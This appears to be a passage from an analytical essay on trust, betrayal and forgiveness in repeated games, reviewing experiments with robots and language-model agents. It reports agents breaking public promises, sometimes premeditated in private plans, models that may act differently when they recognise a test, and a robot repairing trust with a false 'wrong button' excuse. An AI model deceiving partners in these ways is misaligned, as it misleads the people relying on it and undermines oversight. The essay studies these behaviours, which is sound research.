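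The experimenter followed a script that rewarded the second robot and punished the first, so the second robot's better result was largely predetermined. Each round took place only once per condition, so Wagner could not assess statistical significance. The experiment shows that a robot can use such a test to change its conduct in real time, but not whether people would notice the change and trust the robot more.

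### What could the robots have gained?

A machine's good conduct in these games is evidence of integrity only if the machine stood to gain from betrayal. Few of the experiments put it in that position.

| Experiment | Did the machine's own gains guide its choices? | What participants knew about its motives | Did the experimenters vary the temptation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | No, it followed a fixed rule | Only that it was "a robot" or "a human" | No, but it rose with the coins entrusted |
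| Schniter and colleagues | No, it copied past human choices | Exactly how it chose | No, but it rose with the money sent |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Yes, it learned from its payoffs | Only that it was a bot or a human | No |
| Karpus and colleagues | No, it chose at random | That it was aware of the points it could earn | No |

S++ is the only machine in the table that resembles a calculating agent, and people who knew they were playing it never came to treat it as well as they treated a partner they thought was human. The American and Japanese trusters believed that the machine they relied on cared about its own points, and more than three quarters of them trusted it. But they met it only once and had no record of its past behavior, so their trust could not have been a response to its conduct. Crandall and colleagues list problems for future work, including games in which the payoffs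 change from round to round.

The coin game is the clearest case of reliance that grew with experience, but in hindsight participants were still too cautious. The program betrayed a cooperative player once in 16 rounds, so entrusting all 10 coins every time would have gained 15 × 10 − 10, or 140 coins. Entrusting 5 every time would have gained 70.

Participants couldn't know this in advance, but even a cautious estimate from the record supported entrusting more. By the method behind the rule of three, seven rounds without a betrayal put the betrayal rate below about 35%, and entrusting coins is profitable on average as long as the rate is below 50%. Someone who had seen those seven rounds could therefore reasonably have entrusted all their coins in the eighth, and would have lost them.

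The reasoning fails if the robot is calculating. A participant who has entrusted 5 coins seven times has seen it turn down a gain of only 5, so entrusting 10 in the next round goes beyond the evidence. Raising the number a coin or two at a time, as the average participant did, is a better way to learn about such a robot, though a patient one might return the coins until the participant entrusted all 10 and then keep them.

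The experimenters can't tell whether participants entrusted more coins with any of this in mind or simply got used to being paid. A further experiment could separate the two. One group would watch a robot keep faith ten times when betrayal paid 15, and another would watch it do so ten times when betrayal paid 60. Both groups would know that the robot was designed to earn as much as it could, and would then decide how much to entrust to it when betrayal paid 40. If people judge the robot by the temptation it has resisted, the second group should entrust more. If they only count the rounds in which it kept faith, both groups would entrust the same amount, which would not be surprising, since trusters often overlook a human partner's temptation.

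## Do today's language-model agents keep faith with one another?

Researchers can run thousands of games between language models in a few days, without recruiting or paying participants. Early results differed. According to *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Akata and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after a single bad experience, much like the grim trigger strategy. Tewolde and colleagues cite another study of older models that found them more forgiving than people. Newer experiments have tested those models' successors under a wider range of conditions.

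### The same models with and without a future

The CoopEval tests by Tewolde and colleagues match six models with one another and with copies of themselves. The models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before answering. Every model is instructed to maximise its own points.

The models play the trust game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two others. In the public goods game, each of three players can give up 1 point to produce 1.5 points, which all three share equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player receives that number. Otherwise both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and a penalty of 2 for the other. The players do well if both name 5, but each gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other.

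Tewolde and colleagues ran each game once with no support for cooperation, then with several arrangements that could support it. Under repetition, the same players keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players get new partners every round and see each partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners. The last two arrangements, mediators and contracts, don't rely on a record.

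The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Game | Single round | Repetition | Reputation | Fuller reputation | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
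| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| **All four** | **0.07** | **0.59** | **0.32** | **0.23** | **0.70** | **0.80** |

In the trust game, the same models cooperated almost never in a single round but almost always with a repeated partner, as calculating agents would. Their stated reasons fit this pattern too. According to a judging model, they mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by what a rational opponent would do. A client who had seen one of these agents keep faith for many rounds would therefore have little reason to expect the same on its last job.

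Temptation doesn't explain the differences between games. The formula for repeated dealing requires a δ of at least 0.625 for cooperation in the trust game, 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods, and only 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma. At a δ of 0.8, cooperation should be manageable in all four games and easiest in the traveller's dilemma. Yet the models did badly at that game, partly because GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often undercut their partners in the first round, before anyone had given them a reason to. Much of the shortfall looks like a lack of strategic competence.

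### Why cooperation rose to 0.99

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. Each model began with an equal share of the population, and its share grew or shrank over 1,000 steps according to its payoff. With repeated play, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99.

This simulation changed only the mixture of models, without any model learning. To see why that can be enough, take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section with a δ of 0.8, and suppose half of a population plays grim trigger while the other half always defects. Two grim-trigger players average 10 a round. When one of them meets a defector, it loses 5 in the first round and gets 0 afterwards, which averages −1 with later rounds weighted by δ. The defector gets 15 and then 0, an average of 3. Two defectors get 0.

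A grim-trigger player meets each type half the time, so it averages 4.5, while a defector averages 1.5. Users who copy the more successful strategy will switch to grim trigger. As they do, grim-trigger players meet one another more often and score higher, until the population average rises from 3 to 10.

The result depends on the starting mixture and on repeated play. If fewer than one player in eight began with grim trigger, the defectors would score higher and take over. In the single-round games, the same process lowered CoopEval's average from 0.07 to 0.02 because it drove out GPT-4o, which had cooperated about half the time.

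A score of 0.99 therefore describes a market from which users have already removed the worst partners. An agent that enters a mixed market today faces conditions closer to 0.59. The simulation also included no agent built to exploit the others, which Tewolde and colleagues leave to later work. They played each combination of models only three times, so the overall averages are more reliable than the ranking of any two models.

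### Why reputation worked less well

Changing partners cut the score from 0.59 to 0.32, even though players could see each new partner's record. Adding the records of earlier partners lowered it further, to 0.23. In theory, the extra information should help observers tell punishment from cheating. The models may have had trouble using it because it came as a deeply nested list of who had played whom, and they had to judge for themselves what counted as good conduct.

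The models did punish defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Taken at face value, this gives an agent a reason to abandon even an identity with a good record, since it would be treated better with no record at all. In a market, newcomers normally get worse treatment than participants with good records.

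A less worrying explanation is that the models were reacting to their own earlier losses. Every player started at the same time, so only first-round partners had no history. By the time a model met a partner that had just cooperated, it might already have lost points to another player. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the partner's record with that of the model's own experience. Letting newcomers join halfway through would separate the two effects.

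Tewolde and colleagues also found that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with basic reputations, cooperation seemed to improve as future rounds became less likely. On the same scale, the score rose from 0.32 at a δ of 0.9 to 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.54 at 0.7. A calculating agent should instead become less cooperative as δ falls.

The scoring method may account for some of this. The experimenters ran a fixed number of rounds, 15 in the main tests, and gave later rounds less weight to reflect the chance that they would never happen. The first round makes up about 30% of the score at a δ of 0.7, but little more than 10% at 0.9, so if cooperation declines over time, a lower δ raises the score even when the models behave the same way. With repeated partners, changing δ made little difference, as expected when all three values are above the threshold of 0.5.

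Other models have coped well with changing partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares five models with human players over 100 rounds.

| Player | Total with a fixed partner | Total with changing partners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 300 | 300 |
| Falcon | 293 | 285 |
| Gemma | 289 | 270 |
| Llama | 240 | 233 |
| Phi | 177 | 248 |
| Human average | 212 | 157 |

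People earned much less when their partners changed, while four of the models earned about the same and Phi earned more. Qwen cooperated in every round and received the full 3 points each time, so its partners must have always cooperated too. This shows that some models can keep cooperation going among strangers, but Qwen was never betrayed, so its record doesn't show how it would respond to betrayal.

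### Mediators and contracts

In CoopEval, a mediator is a program that plays on behalf of any player who asks it to. Everyone knows its rule in advance. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good rule is:

*If both players delegate, keep faith for both. If only one delegates, defect for that player.*

With the payoffs from the first section, suppose B delegates. If A also delegates, both get 10. If A defects on its own, the mediator defects for B, and A gets 0. If B defects without delegating, A gets 0 whether it delegates or defects. If B keeps faith without delegating, A gets 15 either way. A player therefore never gets less by delegating than by defecting, and gets more when the other player delegates. The mediator's rule resembles Tennenholtz's program, which keeps faith only with a copy of itself, but neither player has to read the other's code.

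A contract can remove the incentive to defect by changing the payoffs. If both players agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 6, defecting against a faithful partner brings 15 − 6 = 9, which is less than the 10 from keeping faith. Against a defector, keeping faith brings −5 + 6 = 1, while defecting brings 0 because the two payments cancel out. Keeping faith is therefore better whatever the other player does. Any payment above 5 would have this effect, because without the contract a player gains 5 by defecting against a faithful partner and loses 5 by keeping faith with a defector.

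In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, the models wrote these rules themselves. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the players voted on the proposals. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. One good proposal was often enough, since a model could accept a proposal it couldn't have designed. GPT-4o and Qwen delegated to the winning mediator less reliably, which helps explain why contracts had the higher average.

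Contracts can also move points from one player to another. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each gets when everyone cooperates. These figures varied widely between runs, but they show that one player can do badly even when the total is high. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

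Both arrangements work in a single round between strangers, where a record of past behavior helps least, but they need a reliable party to carry them out. CoopEval's software tracked every move and transferred every payment correctly. In a real market, someone has to establish that an agent defected before making it pay, as with stakes and escrow.

### What the models promise and what they do

CoopEval's players can't talk to one another, but in *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let agents make promises. Five agents play for ten rounds. In each round, they write private plans, take turns announcing publicly what they will do, and then choose their real actions in private. After seeing the results, the agents rate one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings inform their next plans.

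The experiment has 126 conditions, each repeated 20 times. In 18 of the conditions, all five agents run on the same model. The table shows how often those agents did something other than what they had announced.

| Game | What each agent decides | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weakest link | How hard to work, when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 0.0% | 15.3% | 25.0% |
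| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared pool | 19.8% | 25.5% | 87.6% |
| Diner's dilemma | Whether to order an expensive dish when all split the bill | 26.7% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar | Whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half go | 36.6% | 49.3% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 53.8% | 74.2% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to volunteer, when everyone suffers if nobody does | 61.9% | 29.2% | 65.7% |

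No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the six games. Llama was the most reliable of the three in the tragedy of the commons but the least reliable in the other five.

Claude's perfect score in the weakest-link game is no evidence that it can resist temptation, because keeping its word there also earned it the most points. Each agent earns three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice its own effort. The Claude agents earned 5 points each in every round, which is possible only if all of them chose the maximum effort of 5. An agent that broke its word by secretly dropping to 4 would have earned 4 points instead of 5.

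### When a broken promise does no harm

In the diner's dilemma, each agent earns 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all five order the expensive one. If only one orders the expensive dish, that agent earns 6.80 and the others earn 1.80 each. The temptation, meaning the gain from being the only agent to switch from the cheap dish, is therefore 3.80.

GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke nearly all their announcements in this game. The GPT agents promised to order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, so all five got a payoff of 2. The Llama agents said they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and averaged 2.99. Only the GPT agents defected in the trust game's sense, because nobody lost by believing Llama's false statements.

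Something similar happened in the El Farol bar game, where Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed at home. This harmed nobody, but two of the five agents could have gone and earned 10 points each.

Counting broken promises can also make a group look better than it is. In the first round of the diner's dilemma, every Claude agent broke its promise, but in the second only 6% did. Their earnings stayed at about 2 because they kept ordering the expensive dish and began to admit it. GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern in the public goods game. Its rate of broken announcements fell from 97% to 5%, while its earnings stayed near the 5 points that agents get when nobody contributes. Claude improved more in that game, with its earnings rising from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50, as it became more honest.

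An agent's honesty about its plan to defect still helps a partner who can leave. If an agent admits that it will overcharge, its client can go elsewhere. The agents in these games could not leave their partners.

### Lasting winners and losers

The other 108 conditions mix models. Shi and colleagues found the clearest inequality in the diner's dilemma, which in mixed groups brought these average earnings:

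| Group | The single agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---:|---:|
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude, four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |

Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but Claude and GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish regardless. Each time a lone Llama agent ordered the cheap dish while the other four agents ordered the expensive one, it lost 3.80 and saved each of them 1.20. Its average payoff of 0.02 among Claude agents and their average of 2.62 both imply that it did this about half the time.

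The gap appeared in the first round and was still there in the tenth. Llama could have protected itself by always ordering the expensive dish, which would have earned it 2. It saw the others' choices after every round and rated their trustworthiness, but it didn't adjust its orders enough to close the gap. Letting Llama announce last, after hearing everyone else, lowered its average among GPT agents to 0.23.

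Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as talk. This fits how Llama responded to others' promises, but Llama broke about half of its own in the same games. The conclusion also makes it hard to explain why Llama came out ahead by 2.85 in the reported earnings when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents.

One agent can earn far more than others without taking advantage of them. In the El Farol bar game, a lone Claude agent earned 7.40 while four Llama agents earned almost nothing. The Llama agents had stayed at home, and Claude took nothing from them by going to the bar.

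### Do private plans reveal intent?

GPT-5.2 had planned to break almost every promise it broke in the diner's dilemma, but fewer than 5% of those it broke in the volunteer's dilemma. Shi and colleagues call the planned cases premeditated, though they warn that a plan is text the model produces and may not reflect what drives its choices.

The experiment's design gives further reason for caution. Each agent must say separately what it plans to do and what it will say in public, which suggests that the two might differ. The agent then sees its own plan again when it makes its final choice, and this reminder may explain some of the agreement between plan and action.

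A related experiment had nearly the opposite result. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play the same six games for a single round. The experimenters told each model what it had announced, instead of letting it write a plan or choose its own promise, and asked what it would do. The models broke 56.6% of these promises, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the models usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

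So models described the deception in advance when they had to plan their announcements, and barely mentioned it otherwise. The models and games differ somewhat between the experiments, but the simplest explanation is that models write about what the instructions bring up. A plan to deceive is still a useful warning because it often predicts what the agent will do, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the agent will keep its word.

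The single-round experiment also shows that harm to others affected the models' choices. When they could gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, they broke it 72.9% of the time. When the gain came at the group's expense, they did so 38.4% of the time. These two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so part of the gap may come from differences between the games. The models also hadn't made these promises themselves, and may have broken them more readily than they would have broken their own.

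### The instruction to maximise points

In all these promise games, as in CoopEval, the agent's instructions are to maximise its own payoff, so a model that defects in a single round is following them. If we think of the experimenter as the agent's client, defecting keeps faith with the client, even though it betrays the other player.

This makes the results a reasonable guide to what a model would do for an owner who cares only about profit, but a poor guide to what it would do on its own. Owners do give such instructions, as in the simulated vending-machine business. Someone who deals with another person's agent usually can't see its instructions, so it would be prudent to assume the agent may defect when no later loss deters it.

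Small changes in wording could also matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes testing this by keeping the payoffs of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma fixed while varying how the instructions present the game, what character the model is asked to play, and how it receives the record of earlier rounds. If cooperation changes with any of these, an experimenter can't attribute the cooperation to the payoffs alone.

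Shi and colleagues told their agents about a single round of planning, announcing and choosing, but not that more rounds would follow. An agent in the first round therefore had no stated reason to protect its reputation, which may be why so many first-round promises were false. CoopEval's players, by contrast, knew there was an 80% chance of another round.

### Familiar games and short ones

Models have been trained on many textbooks and articles that discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues tried to hide the game by calling the actions A0 and A1, but this didn't always work. In one answer they reprint, Gemini identifies the game as a classic Prisoner's Dilemma and then derives the textbook solution. The diner's dilemma and the El Farol bar are also well known, and the instructions for the second include the bar's name.

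A model that recognises a game may repeat what it has read about it. That could make its judgement look better in familiar games than in unfamiliar ones, as the scores for the traveller's dilemma suggest. It might also treat the points as part of an exercise, much as a model may behave differently when it recognises a safety test. A purchasing agent that handles invoices and complaints would see fewer clues that it was in a game or a test.

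The games are also short, with ten rounds in the promise experiments and 15 in CoopEval's main tests. Every round offers the same payoffs, so an agent has no reason to behave well early on to win a larger prize later, and the experiments can't detect an agent that would do so if the stakes rose. The 100-round games are longer, but the models with the best records in them had partners that cooperated almost as steadily as they did.

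### Would a larger temptation change the result?

Several experiments have varied the size of the payoffs. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) scales all the payoffs in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma up or down together. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) does the same in an experiment where models learn how similar they are to their partner. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 made no real difference to how often the models cooperated.

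This shouldn't surprise us. If we multiply the payoffs in the first section's table by 10, the temptation rises from 5 to 50, but everything the agent would lose by giving in also grows tenfold, and the minimum δ stays at 1/3. A calculating agent has no more reason to defect than before, so its steady conduct doesn't show that it would resist a prize much larger than its normal earnings.

The same experiment also increased the benefits of cooperation relative to the other payoffs. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always, even with partners that were only 10% to 30% similar to them, and Claude cooperated more often. GPT's behaviour didn't change. Like a calculating agent, most of these models therefore respond to the balance of payoffs but not to their overall size.

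A more direct test would raise T, the trustee's immediate payoff from betrayal, and keep everything else the same. CoopEval's trust game could be used for this with few changes. At a δ of 0.8, keeping faith is worth 50 to the trustee. If the truster never trusts again after a betrayal, defecting is worth T plus 16 from the later rounds, at 4 a round. A calculating agent should therefore keep faith until T passes 34.

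CoopEval sets T at 20, well below that point, so calculating and steadfast agents should both keep faith. Experimenters could run the same game with T at 20, 30, 40 and 200. A calculating agent should start to defect somewhere between 30 and 40, while a steadfast one would keep cooperating. Running each version with and without the instruction to maximise points would show whether any defection came from the model or from that instruction.

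## Can an agent regain trust after a betrayal?

Suppose a purchasing agent with a clean record pays $300 for a printer that other shops sell for $200. It may have made an isolated error, such as misreading a price. It may be unable to judge what printers are worth. Or the seller may have paid it $60 to overspend. The client's bill is the same in all three cases. But an isolated error is a poor guide to the next order, while incompetence will show up again on similar orders, and an agent that took this bribe will probably take others.

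Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, study this difficulty in a noisy Prisoner's Dilemma, where each move has a small chance of being switched to its opposite. *The Condition for Generous Trust* (2016) adds chance failures and hidden information to a 100-round trust game, and looks for a balance between punishment and forgiveness.

If accidents never happened, one bad order would prove that an agent wasn't steadfast. Suppose instead that accidents spoil 2% of orders, regardless of the agent, and that the client is 90% sure her agent is steadfast. Then an order goes wrong that offered a betrayal payoff of 60, at which a calculating agent would defect 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her confidence falls to 36%. If accidents spoiled 10% of orders, it would fall only to 71%. If the order had offered a betrayal payoff of 15, at which neither kind of agent would defect, her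 confidence in the agent's integrity should stay at 90%, though she might doubt its competence.

So the client can learn something about the cause by asking what the agent stood to gain and by looking for a pattern. If random slips are as likely to favour her as the seller, the chance that ten in a row favour the seller is 1 in 1,024. Such a run would make random slips an unlikely explanation, but it wouldn't rule out incompetence, because a gullible agent also overpays every time. People may find a machine's failures especially hard to classify. In an online experiment on robots' technical failures, with 743 observations, Zhang (2021) found that the usual division between competence and integrity doesn't apply neatly to machines.

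### How one slip starts a feud

Two trading agents both play tit-for-tat, and in the second week A defects by mistake.

| Week | A | B | A receives | B receives |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Keeps faith | Keeps faith | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Keeps faith | 15 | −5 |
| 3 | Keeps faith | Defects | −5 | 15 |
| 4 | Defects | Keeps faith | 15 | −5 |
| 5 | Keeps faith | Defects | −5 | 15 |

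Each agent copies the other's last move, so they take turns retaliating and average 5 a week instead of 10. Another slip might end the feud, or it might leave both of them defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, two such players will in the long run do no better than players who choose at random, however rare the slips are. (Grim trigger does worse still, since one slip ends cooperation for good.)

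The encyclopedia also describes a tournament in which every move had a 10% chance of changing. Tit-for-tat finished sixth out of 21, behind programs including tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) says that tit-for-two-tats forgives accidents while still resisting exploitation. The claim about exploitation seems too generous, because a partner that knows the rule can defect every other week, averaging 12.5 and leaving its victim 2.5.

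### How much forgiveness is safe?

Generous tit-for-tat avoids this weakness by forgiving some defections at random. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it cooperates after a defection with probability g.

A partner could try to exploit it by defecting once and then behaving well. The defection gains T − R. In the next round the partner loses R − S if the generous player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. Defecting once therefore doesn't pay if (1 − g)(R − S) is at least T − R. The partner could also defect in every round, receiving T whenever the generous player forgave it and P otherwise. That doesn't pay if gT + (1 − g)P is at most R. Solving both conditions for g gives a limit that the mathematician Per Molander published in 1985:

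**g = the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).**

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both expressions equal one half, so a player can safely forgive every second defection. With the payoffs in the table above, both equal two thirds. For Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the limit is one third. (The encyclopedia prints 25%, but its own formula gives one third.)

The formula assumes a game so long that the next round counts as much as this one. If the next round counts only 80% as much (δ = 0.8), the limit for our payoffs falls from 67% to 58%. A larger temptation has a much stronger effect. Raising T from 15 to 20, with the other payoffs unchanged, cuts the limit from 67% to 33%, and at 25 it reaches zero. A level of forgiveness that is safe on ordinary orders can therefore encourage cheating on a large one.

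An agent with many partners may have reason to forgive more. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* that agents need to be more forgiving when their simultaneous relationships affect one another. But forgiveness is pointless if errors are so common that a partner's moves hardly reflect its intentions.

### Making amends

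The agent that slipped can also help end the feud. Under contrite tit-for-tat, which Sugden proposed in 1986 along with his idea of standing, a player that defects without provocation loses its good standing. It then cooperates in the next round and doesn't respond in kind when its partner retaliates. The partner keeps its good standing because it was provoked, and both cooperate from then on.

In the example, A would receive 15 and then −5, a total of 10 over two weeks in which it could have had 20. A would have lost the same amount by defecting deliberately. Against a generous partner at the two-thirds limit, a deliberate defection would have brought 15 and then an average of 5, the same total as two honest weeks. Contrition therefore restores cooperation after an accident without making deliberate betrayal more profitable.

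This fits the results of *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995), which used tournaments, simulated populations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that hadn't adapted to noise. Among players that had, contrite tit-for-tat was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov, a rule that repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one, wasn't robust. Against a partner that always defects, it cooperates every other round.

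Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, simulated populations that began with only defectors and gained new strategies by random mutation. Contrite tit-for-tat or a close relative took over in 79 of 100 runs when the temptation to defect was high and in 71 of 100 when it was low.

Those simulations included mistakes in carrying out a move but not in perceiving one, and contrition can't correct mistakes in perception. Suppose B wrongly believes that A has defected. B retaliates, thinking itself justified. A sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates too, and the feud begins again. Contrition works only if both sides agree on who wronged whom. Trading programs could largely agree on this by keeping a shared, signed log of what each one sent and when, though the log wouldn't show whether the goods were of acceptable quality.

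### How people react when a robot breaks its word

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, had 82 people each play a tablet game against a small humanoid robot. Both players scored points by shooting asteroids over ten one-minute rounds. Occasionally one of them received a bonus that let the player either blast every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent for 15 seconds. Before the third round, the robot promised not to freeze the participant, but then did so anyway.

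The robot exclaimed to some participants that it had hit the wrong button, which made the breach look like incompetence. With others it celebrated. After the round it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. In the next round the participant received a bonus and could retaliate by freezing the robot. Participants who did so gained fewer points from their bonus, about 58 on average, compared with 90 from blasting asteroids.

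| What the robot did after breaking its promise | Participants who froze it at the first opportunity |
|---|---:|
| Blamed the wrong button, then apologised | 14.3% |
| Blamed the wrong button, then denied it | 28.6% |
| Celebrated, then apologised | 30.0% |
| Celebrated, then denied it | 60.0% |

Each group had only 20 or 21 people, and the difference between the last two rows is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Still, celebrating and denying each clearly increased retaliation across the whole experiment.

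The result differs from an earlier one with humans. Kim and colleagues (2004) found that people trusted a job applicant accused of deliberately filing a false tax return more after a denial than after an apology. But those people knew only that the applicant had been accused. The players in the robot experiment had just been frozen and had heard the robot cheer, so a denial could hardly have persuaded them.

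Participants' questionnaire answers didn't match their behaviour. The group that retaliated most didn't report significantly less trust than the others at the end of the game. Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was an immediate reaction, while the questionnaire answers reflected a more considered view. Retaliation also became less common. Among those who had heard the robot celebrate, 45% froze it at the first opportunity, and about 19% on average at the next two. The experiment can't separate the effect of time passing from the effect of the robot breaking no more promises.

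The first row is the most worrying. The robot's claim that it had pressed the wrong button worked well, but it was false, because the experimenters had programmed the robot to break its promise. A calculating agent that had just betrayed someone would say the same thing. Sebo and colleagues urge caution about robots that repair trust by deception. They note that in the study with humans, people trusted the applicant less after a denial that turned out to be a lie than they would have after an apology.

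In *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023), a robot that broke a promise lost significantly more trust than one that offered a general apology.

### Three mistakes

*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested what happens when a robot keeps failing. According to *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information news item about the experiment, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. Depending on the group, the robot responded to each mistake by apologising, denying responsibility, explaining what had happened or promising to do better.

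None of the four strategies, apologies, explanations, promises and denials, fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in people's eyes. The first three worked about equally well. They restored people's belief that the robot meant well, but not their belief in its ability or integrity. Denials were consistently the least effective.

Someone who has seen a robot fail three times has good reason to doubt its ability, and an apology is no evidence that it can now do the job. Esterwood draws a similar lesson, that a robot should master a task before trying to win back trust. The drop in perceived integrity is harder to justify, since the failures were mistakes and the robot gained nothing by them. People seem to let doubts about a robot's ability affect their view of its integrity. The university's news item also extends the finding to trust between humans, but an experiment with a robot can't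 support that.

### Does forgiveness invite betrayal?

A client who forgives easily will keep good agents that have accidents, but she will also reduce the penalty bad agents face for betraying her. We can calculate by how much in the earlier weekly trust game, with a δ of 0.8. The client notices every betrayal, but she also mistakes one in ten honest orders for a betrayal. After any apparent betrayal, she suspends the agent and then takes it back.

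| Length of suspension | Value of always keeping faith | Largest betrayal payoff it deters |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 week | 46.3 | 16.7 |
| 2 weeks | 43.7 | 21.3 |
| 4 weeks | 40.4 | 27.2 |
| 8 weeks | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Permanent | 35.7 | 35.7 |

Replacing a permanent ban with a one-week suspension makes an honest relationship worth 30% more to the agent, and to the client too if she values the future as the agent does. But it more than halves the largest betrayal payoff she can deter. If no order has a betrayal payoff above 15, one week is enough and a longer suspension loses good business. If an order might have a payoff of 30, she needs six weeks. She could instead handle that order herself and keep the one-week suspension for the rest, which is probably the easiest way to deter betrayal without giving up the benefits of leniency.

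Pardoning every first offence is a much worse policy, because an agent that knows it can betray once without punishment will save that betrayal for its most lucrative order.

### What could earn trust back

Penalties can start small and grow. Gradual tit-for-tat, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, answers each new offence with one more defection than the last, then cooperates twice to make peace. It won tournaments against a selection of strong strategies, including tit-for-tat, though a later program beat it in the same field. Growing penalties are light for an agent that has rare accidents and heavy for a habitual cheat. But the lightest penalty comes first, so a patient cheat would again wait for its best opportunity. A client could avoid that by basing the penalty on both what the agent stood to gain and how often it has offended.

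Harsher punishment doesn't necessarily help. In *Direct reciprocity with costly punishment*, Rand, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008) gave players the extra option of giving up some of their own payoff to punish a partner, and generous tit-for-tat still prevailed. If agents can change their names, they can also escape any penalty worse than starting over. An agent facing an eight-week suspension will come back as a newcomer if newcomers have to work unpaid for only one week.

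Compensation works even if the client doesn't know why an order went wrong. Suppose the agent must repay her loss of 15 whenever an order fails. If accidents spoil one order in fifty, an honest agent pays an average of 0.3 per order. An agent that betrays her for 15 must pay it all back and forgoes the 10 it would have earned honestly, so she can keep using it the following week. Repaying her loss isn't enough for larger temptations, because an agent that gained 100 would still keep 85. The payment must therefore be at least T − R, or twice that if she notices only half of all betrayals. The agent must also have the money, which is a reason to require a stake in advance.

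*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (2015) supports this with a model in which players that break an agreement can apologise by giving up some of their payoff. Forgiveness survived in the simulated populations if the apology was sincere, which was tested by varying how much payoff the apologiser gave up. Any cheat can apologise when it requires no sacrifice, and the robot experiments tested only apologies of that kind.

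Probation on small orders gives an agent the chance to improve that Esterwood fears robots may never get. It works well when the client doubts the agent's competence. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the agent now fails on 1% of orders or on 10%. Twenty clean orders, however small, would make her 87% sure of the lower rate, provided they are as difficult as the ones it will face later. Small orders are nearly useless when she doubts its integrity, because a calculating agent will behave well on them to get the large ones back. To test integrity, she would have to keep the temptation while limiting what she could lose, for example by having a confederate pose as a seller and offer a bribe. Even if she learns nothing from probation, the income the agent loses during it deters betrayal in the same way as a suspension.

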